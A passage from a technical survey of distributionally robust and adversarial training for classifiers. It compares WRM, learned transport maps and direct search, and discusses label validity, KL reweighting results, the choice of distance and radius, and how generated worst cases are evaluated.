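The formula is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its slope. In the running example with $\theta=0$, the point $2$ has loss $2$ and slope $2$. At $\gamma=0.1$ the formula gives $2.20$, and the exact value is $2.22$. At $\gamma=1/2$ it gives $3$, and the exact value is $4$, so the approximation is poor once the points move far.

Volpi and colleagues work out what this penalty does in a standard classifier when the adversary moves points in the last hidden layer. The final layer has a weight vector $\theta_j$ for each class $j$ and assigns that class a probability $p_j$. For an image whose true class is $y$, the penalty is proportional to

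$$\Big\|\theta_y-\sum_j p_j\theta_j\Big\|^2 .$$

This penalty pulls the probability-weighted average of the weight vectors towards the weight vector of the correct class, whereas many common penalties pull all the weights towards zero. Suppose there are two classes and a single hidden feature, with a weight of $1$ for the correct class and $-1$ for the other. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the average weight is $0.8$ and its squared difference from the correct class's weight is $0.04$. At 50%, the average is $0$ and the squared difference is $1$, 25 times as large. The penalty therefore falls mainly on images the classifier is unsure about, which are usually the ones that a small change can push into another class.

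Measurements by Sinha and colleagues fit this account. They ran the penalised search against each trained classifier and recorded how far the test images moved. The average squared distance differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for WRM, as one would expect if training had flattened the loss around the images. But a loss that is flat near the data may not be flat farther away, which is consistent with WRM's weaker results against large attacks.

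### Unseen conditions

Volpi and colleagues' method, adversarial data augmentation, prepares a classifier for new kinds of images rather than for attacks. It trains on data from a single source, with no examples from the new conditions. This is harder than domain adaptation, the more common setting, in which the training algorithm has examples from the new conditions, usually without labels. It is also harder than the setting of most work on generalising to unknown conditions, which trains on data from several known sources.

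They tested the method on handwritten digits and on semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. The street scenes used for testing came from different seasons and weather conditions than those used for training. On both tasks, their models improved performance across a range of target data sets not used in training.

These results concern natural shifts. They support the whole procedure rather than worst-case samples alone, because the procedure also keeps the samples from earlier rounds, measures distance in the hidden layer, and chooses among models trained with different penalties.

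Sinha and colleagues had also tested WRM under changed conditions, though with a controller instead of a classifier. The controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, an adversary shifted the state that followed each action, with a penalty for the distance of the shift. Under the original conditions, both this controller and an ordinary one balanced the pole for nearly all 400 steps. The table shows the average length of an attempt over 1,000 trials after changes that made the task harder.

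| Change to the system | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole twice as heavy | 150 | 334 |
| Pole half as long | 245 | 400 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 190 | 399 |

The adversary had never changed the physics directly, so protection against shifted states carried over to a different kind of change. The task is small, with two actions and 450 combinations of the pole's angle and speed. The only baseline is ordinary training, so the table does not show whether random disturbances would have helped as much.

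### A learned map against separate searches

Xu and colleagues trained classifiers with FlowDRO's learned map and used WRM as the baseline. Their method alternates a few updates of the map with one update of the classifier. They ran it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both with all ten classes and with two classes chosen at random. They then used PGD to attack the test images, limiting either the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the largest change to any pixel.

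The paper plots error rates as curves against the size of the change each attack makes to an image, given as a fraction of the size of a typical image measured in the same way. Below a fraction of about $0.2$, the classifiers trained with the map made slightly fewer errors than WRM's, except in one of the two-class tests on CIFAR-10. Above that, they made clearly fewer errors.

A fraction of $0.2$ allows a much stronger attack under the largest-change limit than under the Euclidean limit. An average MNIST image has a Euclidean size of about $9.2$, so the Euclidean limit allows a change of size $1.84$, enough to turn three pixels from black to white or to change all 784 pixels by about $0.07$ on a scale from $0$ to $1$. The largest-change limit lets every pixel change by $0.2$, so the Euclidean size of the change can reach $5.6$.

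Both methods used $\gamma=5$. On MNIST they moved the pixels directly, and each digit class had its own map. On CIFAR-10 they moved codes of 192 numbers, which a decoder turned back into images for the classifier. The classifier was a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The map was updated two or three times for every update of the classifier, and WRM's inner search was adjusted so that both methods took the same training time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would do better if each ran until it stopped improving.

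### The same question on image features

In July 2026, Zhu, Zhu and Xie reported an experiment whose results were less favourable to the map. A fixed vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, turned each CIFAR-10 image into 768 numbers, or features. The classifier, a network with three hidden layers, took these features as input, and the adversary changed only the features.

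They compared a learned map with two methods that search for each point separately. The first was 15 steps of gradient ascent, as in WRM. The second was up to 100 iterations of L-BFGS, a memory-saving version of the BFGS solver from the previous section. A fourth method applied the map and then ran L-BFGS from the result. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds at four penalty strengths, equivalent to $\gamma$ values of $1$, $10$, $100$ and $1{,}000$. They tested the classifiers with a 50-step PGD attack that could change the features by up to 20% of their Euclidean norm.

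Classifiers trained with the map alone were consistently less accurate under attack than those trained with direct search. Using the map as a starting point for L-BFGS brought accuracy under attack to within 0.7 percentage points of direct search, with less computation. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 98%.

The map can therefore reduce the computation needed for training even when its samples are not good enough by themselves. But each sample then needs gradients through the classifier again, which removes part of the map's appeal. Used alone, the map still generates samples much faster, because it takes one pass through a network not much larger than the classifier, while L-BFGS may take 100 iterations.

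In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhu, Zhu and Xie switched off the proximal term, which keeps the worst case close to its previous position. They used it in a smaller test with two-dimensional data, where the map found several separate regions of high loss, much as methods that move each point directly do. It is unknown whether the term would have narrowed the gap on the 768 features.

### Why the two results differ

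For a fixed classifier and a fixed $\gamma$, no map can do better than an exact search. If training with a map still gives a more robust classifier than training with a search, there are three possible reasons. The search may have stopped short of the worst case. The map's errors may have helped, for example by making the samples more varied. Or the test may have measured something other than the training objective, since PGD sets the same perturbation limit for every image and the penalised problem does not.

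FlowDRO's advantage most likely arose because WRM's search stopped too early. WRM had to fit its search into the time that the map took, and its steps may also have been the wrong size. On the two-dimensional task, Zhu, Zhu and Xie compare a search that uses WRM's original step scaling with an unscaled version that they attribute to the FlowDRO paper. They leave the unscaled version out of their main results because its effective step size differs. Xie co-wrote both papers, so this concern about the baseline comes from the same research group.

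Step size can make a large difference when the penalty is weak. Suppose that the loss has a constant slope and $\gamma=5$. Then 15 steps of gradient ascent cover only 26% of the distance to the worst case with a step size of $0.1$, but 79% with a step size of $0.5$. With the smaller step size, the classifier trains on much milder samples, which would leave it least prepared for large attacks. WRM fell furthest behind under large attacks in the FlowDRO comparison. The step sizes here are only illustrative, so this match suggests but does not prove that small steps caused WRM's weaker results.

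The second experiment also made direct search unusually easy. Its classifier was small and had smooth activation functions, and the search used L-BFGS, which takes account of curvature that plain gradient ascent does not use. A search over pixels follows gradients through a much deeper network, where it may stop at a poor local peak. A map learns from many images at once and may find useful changes that a single search misses. This could give the map an advantage on pixels, but neither experiment isolates that effect.

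The map's task was harder on the features too, because one network had to handle all ten classes, with the label as an additional input. FlowDRO's MNIST experiment used a separate network for each class. The map also received only three updates for each classifier update, so it may have lagged behind the changing classifier. Giving the map more updates per round would test this.

Even the stronger results on features do not show that the complete image classifier resists attacks. Nobody trained the transformer to be robust, and a barely visible change to an image might move its features by more than the 20% that the attack allowed. Conversely, some attacked features may not correspond to any image. Much of the 98% clean accuracy also comes from the transformer, which supplied the same features to every method.

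### Corruptions, shifts and missing comparisons

There is less evidence on common corruptions than on attacks. Zhu, Zhu and Xie also measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions such as noise and blur, and plotted the results for each method. The corruption changes the image before the transformer processes it, so the test covers the whole system. A high score could still come mainly from the transformer, so only the differences between training methods are evidence about the effect of worst-case samples. GAS-DRO's tests on corrupted digits and on digits in other handwriting, described earlier, combine corruption with a natural shift, but they used a very small classifier.

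Xu and colleagues tested their robust classifiers only under PGD attacks, so we can't infer from their results how the classifiers would perform on photographs from another camera or country. The threshold example shows why, since the threshold that survived the smaller attack did worse when every point moved down together.

Repeating the pixel experiment with a stronger baseline could help resolve the disagreement about learned maps. The baseline would use WRM's original step scaling and a solver such as L-BFGS. The experiment would compare the methods at equal training time and again after each inner search has converged. If the learned map still did better at convergence, its samples would have some benefit beyond speed.

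FlowDRO compares its map only with WRM, so it also leaves out adversarial training with PGD. Sinha and colleagues did include PGD training, which overtook WRM when attacks were large. The map's clearest advantage over WRM was also under large attacks, but this doesn't show that it would beat PGD training there.

It is also hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from choosing the worst samples and how much from training on more varied data. In GAS-DRO's electricity forecasts, ordinary generated samples produced more than half of the improvement. A comparable test for image classifiers would have three groups with equal numbers of images: one with added ordinary synthetic images, one with added noisy copies, and one with added worst-case samples. The test should also include a fourth group that uses adversarial training on synthetic images, since the two methods can be combined.

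The published scores also use different scales for attack size. Attack size is a fraction of the image's size in FlowDRO, a fraction of the feature vector's size in Zhu, Zhu and Xie, and a fixed $0.01$ on CIFAR-10 in Xu and Zhu. The classifiers differ too, and some were pretrained on other data. Ranking all these methods would require testing them with the same classifier, data and attacks.

Those attacks should include some that do not follow the classifier's gradient. Training on worst-case samples flattens the loss around the data, and PGD relies on the gradient of the loss to find adversarial examples. A classifier could therefore score well because PGD missed adversarial examples that exist. Transferred attacks, suggested earlier for the Sinkhorn hypothesis test, would also help, as would searches that use only the classifier's outputs.

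## When do worst-case samples mislead?

### Labels that no longer fit

The robustness tests in the previous section count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the label of the original input. This assumes that the label is still correct after the input changes, and worst-case training assumes the same. Xu and colleagues call it "conventional" to keep the label and change the image, and Cheng and colleagues also keep the label in their MNIST experiment, where the digits deform "towards a different class". If a 4 turns into a 9, a classifier that answers 9 is right but gets a high loss, and the next training step pushes it to call the 9 a 4.

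The threshold example from the previous section shows how this affects a test score. Under an attack of up to $1.2$, the threshold $1$ scored 33% and the threshold $0.3$ scored 67%. The attack moved the low point $0$ to $1.2$ and the high point $2$ to $0.8$. If people call a value high when it exceeds $1$, then the threshold $1$ classified every moved point correctly, and the test ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order.

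Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues asked people to label the moved digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked 40 people to label MNIST digits that had been deliberately altered to change which digit people see. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to $0.4$ on a scale from $0$ to $1$, an automated method succeeded on 37% of the digits, and editing by hand succeeded on 88%.

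One classifier tested on these digits was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of that size. On the automated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts an answer as accurate when it matches the original label, even if people would label the changed digit differently.

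Those digits were deliberately extreme, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, which changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The study's best classifier, trained to resist such attacks, mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label these images. By their answers, 727 were no longer recognisable as the right class, and 39% of those showed a different class. Excluding all 727 raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people from one team are a small panel, but the problem probably grows as classifiers improve, because a good classifier makes few mistakes on images that still show the right class.

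Limiting how far worst-case points move can keep them from crossing into another class with their old labels. A worst-case point moves by $\gamma$ times the slope of the loss at its destination, so if that slope never exceeds $G$, no point moves farther than $\gamma G$. For a logistic classifier with one feature and a weight of $2$, the slope is at most $2$, so $\gamma=1/2$ keeps every move within $1$. The labels then stay correct if inputs of different classes are always more than $1$ apart. For a deep network, $G$ is hard to bound usefully and can change during training. A Wasserstein radius alone gives weaker protection because it limits only the average movement, so some points can still move far past a class boundary.

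The other approach is to change the label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat keeping the old label as a source of error that grows with the size of the change to the sample. They trained a network in the ordinary way on a fixed set of attacked CIFAR-10 images with their old labels. When the changes were fairly large, test error eventually rose as training continued. Even larger random noise did not have this effect. They reduced the overfitting by replacing each label with automatically adjusted class probabilities from a classifier that had already had adversarial training. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) instead mixes the old label with the class that the attack aimed for.

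Relabelling the moved images with a classifier helps only if that classifier correctly labels images made to fool a similar classifier. Asking people to label a random sample of the moved images would give an independent check.

### Reweighting that returns the ordinary classifier

An ambiguity set can also be so large that training on its worst-case distribution brings no benefit. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu et al., 2016) proves such a result for KL balls and other sets formed by reweighting the data.

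Their first theorem concerns the error rate, which counts each point as $0$ or $1$. The adversary can then do only one useful thing, which is to shift weight from correctly classified points to misclassified ones, and it makes no difference which mistakes get the weight. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate $e$. For a KL limit $\eta$, it is the largest $q$ that satisfies

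$$q\log\frac{q}{e}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-e}\le\eta .$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst-case rate of 49.5%, and 20% gives 66%. These worst-case rates rank classifiers in the same order as the ordinary rates, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error. The exception is classifiers with ordinary error rates of about 61% or more, which all tie at a worst-case rate of 100%.

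Training normally uses a smooth loss such as the log-loss, which the second theorem covers. The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that the model can represent any function and that the modeller knows the training distribution exactly. Under these assumptions, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier.

The third theorem gives a weaker result for real models and finite data. If the model has a single numerical output, any point where robust training converges is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. For the KL penalty, that loss is the $\exp(\ell/\lambda)$ of the dual form. The resulting classifier can differ from the ordinary one because robust training gives extra weight to the examples with the largest losses. Some of these examples are outliers or have wrong labels, such as the dog labelled as a cat that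 *Soften to Defend* (2024) points out in CIFAR-10.

Reweighting raised the average ordinary error of linear classifiers on all eight data sets tested, for example from 10.0% to 11.5% on MNIST. The first theorem implies that the worst-case error rose too. The method lowered the worst-case log-loss but raised the error rate it was meant to keep low. However, exponential weights did help the worst group in Michel and colleagues' film-review test.

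Hu and colleagues recommend letting the adversary change only the proportions of groups in the data, which the user defines by class, place or time of collection. On a data set of letters, this cut the worst-case error over class proportions from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. It brought no improvement on satellite images.

Grouping the data is not enough for large networks. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* explains that when a network fits its training data perfectly, it has almost no loss in any group. The adversary can then barely raise the loss by reweighting groups, even if the network does badly on new examples from one of them. *DORO* (2021) changes the risk function so that training does not overfit to outliers.

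The first theorem does not apply when the adversary moves points. The thresholds $0.3$ and $1$ both classify the original data perfectly, but they perform differently when the adversary can move points by up to $0.8$, because the distance from each point to the threshold then matters.

### Distances that ignore the shape of the data

Moving data points can also produce misleading samples. Most arrangements of pixels are not pictures of anything, and real images fill only a thin region of the space. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, argue that Wasserstein distance measures movement in a straight line, which can leave this region and end at samples that could never occur. KL divergence ignores the positions of points, so one isolated, mislabelled point can receive as much weight as a whole group of people. The worst case tends to be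 one of these unrealistic distributions, so training prepares the model for it at the expense of realistic shifts.

Their remedy links each training point to its nearest neighbours and lets probability flow only along the links, from lower loss to higher loss. In the running example, link $-1$ to $0$ and $0$ to $2$. The losses are $0.5$, $0$ and $2$, and the flow along a link is proportional to the difference in loss. The point $0$ gradually gives up its probability, one fifth to $-1$ and four fifths to $2$. The probability at $-1$ stays there, because the only way to $2$ leads through a lower loss. The flow ends with $0.4$ at $-1$ and $0.6$ at $2$, an average loss of $1.4$, whereas free reweighting could reach $2$. (The full method adds a small entropy term and stops after a set number of steps, which takes the place of a radius.)

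Liu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated points. In 95% of them, a misleading feature rose with the outcome, and in the other 5% it fell as the outcome rose. The table gives the prediction error on new data where the reversed relationship was strongest, before and after they corrupted the labels of 20 points.

| Training method | Correct labels | 20 corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.888 | 0.876 |
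| Wasserstein DRO | 0.890 | 0.877 |
| KL DRO | 0.724 | 0.861 |
| Flow between neighbours | 0.496 | 0.550 |

Twenty bad labels removed most of KL DRO's advantage. The flow method kept most of its advantage, but its error on the majority of the training data was $0.493$, compared with $0.339$ for ordinary training.

The test suited the method because the new data lay on the same surfaces as the training data. The links also have to follow the data's shape. When each point was linked to 100 neighbours, the links joined the two groups and the error rose to $0.683$. Another limitation is that the method only reweights training points, so it avoids implausible samples by producing no new ones. Wen and Yang want an ambiguity set to reach beyond the data while staying consistent with it. The generative constraints described earlier encourage this but do not guarantee it.

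### Choosing the radius and the distance

Theory can help set the radius when the only danger is an unrepresentative training set. That danger shrinks as data accumulate, and Hu and colleagues cite work that reduces the divergence limit in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Hu and colleagues keep the limit fixed when the distribution is going to change, because more data from the old distribution won't make the change smaller.

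How large that fixed limit should be is partly a question for validation data. For the grouped adversary, a small limit $\eta$ and the Pearson divergence (the average of $(q/p-1)^2$), Hu and colleagues show that

$$\text{worst-case error}=\text{ordinary error}+\sqrt{\eta}\times\text{spread},$$

where the spread is the standard deviation of the error rate across groups. Cross-validation can estimate both terms.

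Suppose two hospitals each supply half of all patients. Model A is wrong for 5% of patients at one and 25% at the other, so its ordinary error is 15% and its spread is 10 points. Model B is wrong for 18% at both. Model A does better in validation on the current mix, but the formula favours B once $\eta$ exceeds $0.09$, which corresponds to the harder hospital's share rising from 50% to 65%. Every number in this comparison comes from the data except the harder hospital's future share, which depends on things like a planned merger or a ward closure.

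Choosing the distance requires similar knowledge. Measuring one feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by 10,000, and so changes the worst case. Putting all features on a common scale removes this dependence on units, but doesn't show which features are likely to shift.

Two changes to an image can have the same Euclidean size but very different effects on what it shows. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, one change to a photograph of a goldfinch replaces the bird with a pineapple, while another of the same size adds noise that people can't see. They also prove that building a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a distance, one could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

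No distance can therefore be perfect, but some can be better than others. Cheng and colleagues measure movement between compressed codes because they consider it more meaningful than movement between pixels. A modeller with records of a past shift could test such a claim by measuring the shift with each candidate distance. Under a good distance, the real shift would be small compared with an unrealistic change that harms the model about as much. The modeller could also use the size of the past shift as a guide to the radius, provided the next shift is of the same kind.

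### Searches that stop too early

Wrong labels and oversized sets make a model look worse than it is, while an incomplete search makes it look better. If a search finds a distribution with an average loss of $2.93$, the true worst-case loss is at least $2.93$, but the result gives no upper bound.

This is likely when the penalty is weak, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm finds a local solution for large $\gamma$. The CIFAR-10 attacks by Xu and colleagues suggest how large the error can be. Using only the Euclidean PGD attack, without FlowDRO, would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy at that level of change by at least 37 percentage points, assuming the altered images kept their original labels.

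A search from many starting points can still miss the worst peak. If 1% of starting points lead to it, 100 random starts miss it 37% of the time, and in practice nobody knows the percentage. Combining different kinds of search and reporting the highest loss found is better. Even then, a claim of safety needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, such as the certificate that the dual form gives under a strong penalty.

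### Judging a generated worst case

A higher loss is evidence of a better worst-case sample only when the samples being compared have equal transport cost and their labels are still correct. A fair comparison must also control for errors that the generator causes. *VENOM* (2025) uses an image generator to make adversarial images, and a standard classifier recognised only 72% of the generated images before any attack. Without this control, an evaluation would attribute the generator's errors to the attack.

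Plausibility is harder to measure, but recent work has begun to do so. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tests systems that draw road maps from a car's cameras. Its method, MIRAGE, alters driving scenes in ways that are meant to look like ordinary environmental conditions. AI models that interpret images, given no information about the scenes' origins, rated 80% to 84% of the altered scenes as realistic, compared with 96.5% to 98.5% of the originals. Such scores should be checked against human ratings, because automatic measures of image quality predict human perception poorly, as *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for collecting human ratings of adversarial images, notes.

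Worst-case samples should count as diverse when they cause different kinds of failure, because samples can look different for reasons unrelated to the classifier, as the faces generated by Xu and Zhu did. The driving study sorts its worst scenes by whether the system mostly missed road boundaries, mostly detected ones that weren't there, or did both about equally. Counting the kinds of failure a generator finds would be a simple measure of diversity.

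One can test a learned map on unseen inputs by running a careful direct search from the same inputs and comparing the penalised values. In the running example with $\gamma=1/2$, the poorly trained map that multiplies by $1.5$ reaches a value of $7.9$ for a new observation of $3$, while a direct search reaches $9$.

The most demanding test is whether the predicted failures later happen. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* comes close to meeting it, because its experiments found the same kinds of failure in real footage from outside the original data set. This is evidence that the failures are realistic, but it isn't a forecast.

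A Wasserstein worst case allows a sharper test, which compares the model's average loss on new labelled data with the worst case predicted for their distance from the old data. In the running example, the true worst case at a distance of $1.29$ is $3.33$, but three steps of gradient ascent reach only $2.93$. An average loss of $3.1$ on new data at that distance would show that gradient ascent had not found the worst case. A loss above $3.33$ would mean that something outside the model had changed, such as the relation between inputs and labels.
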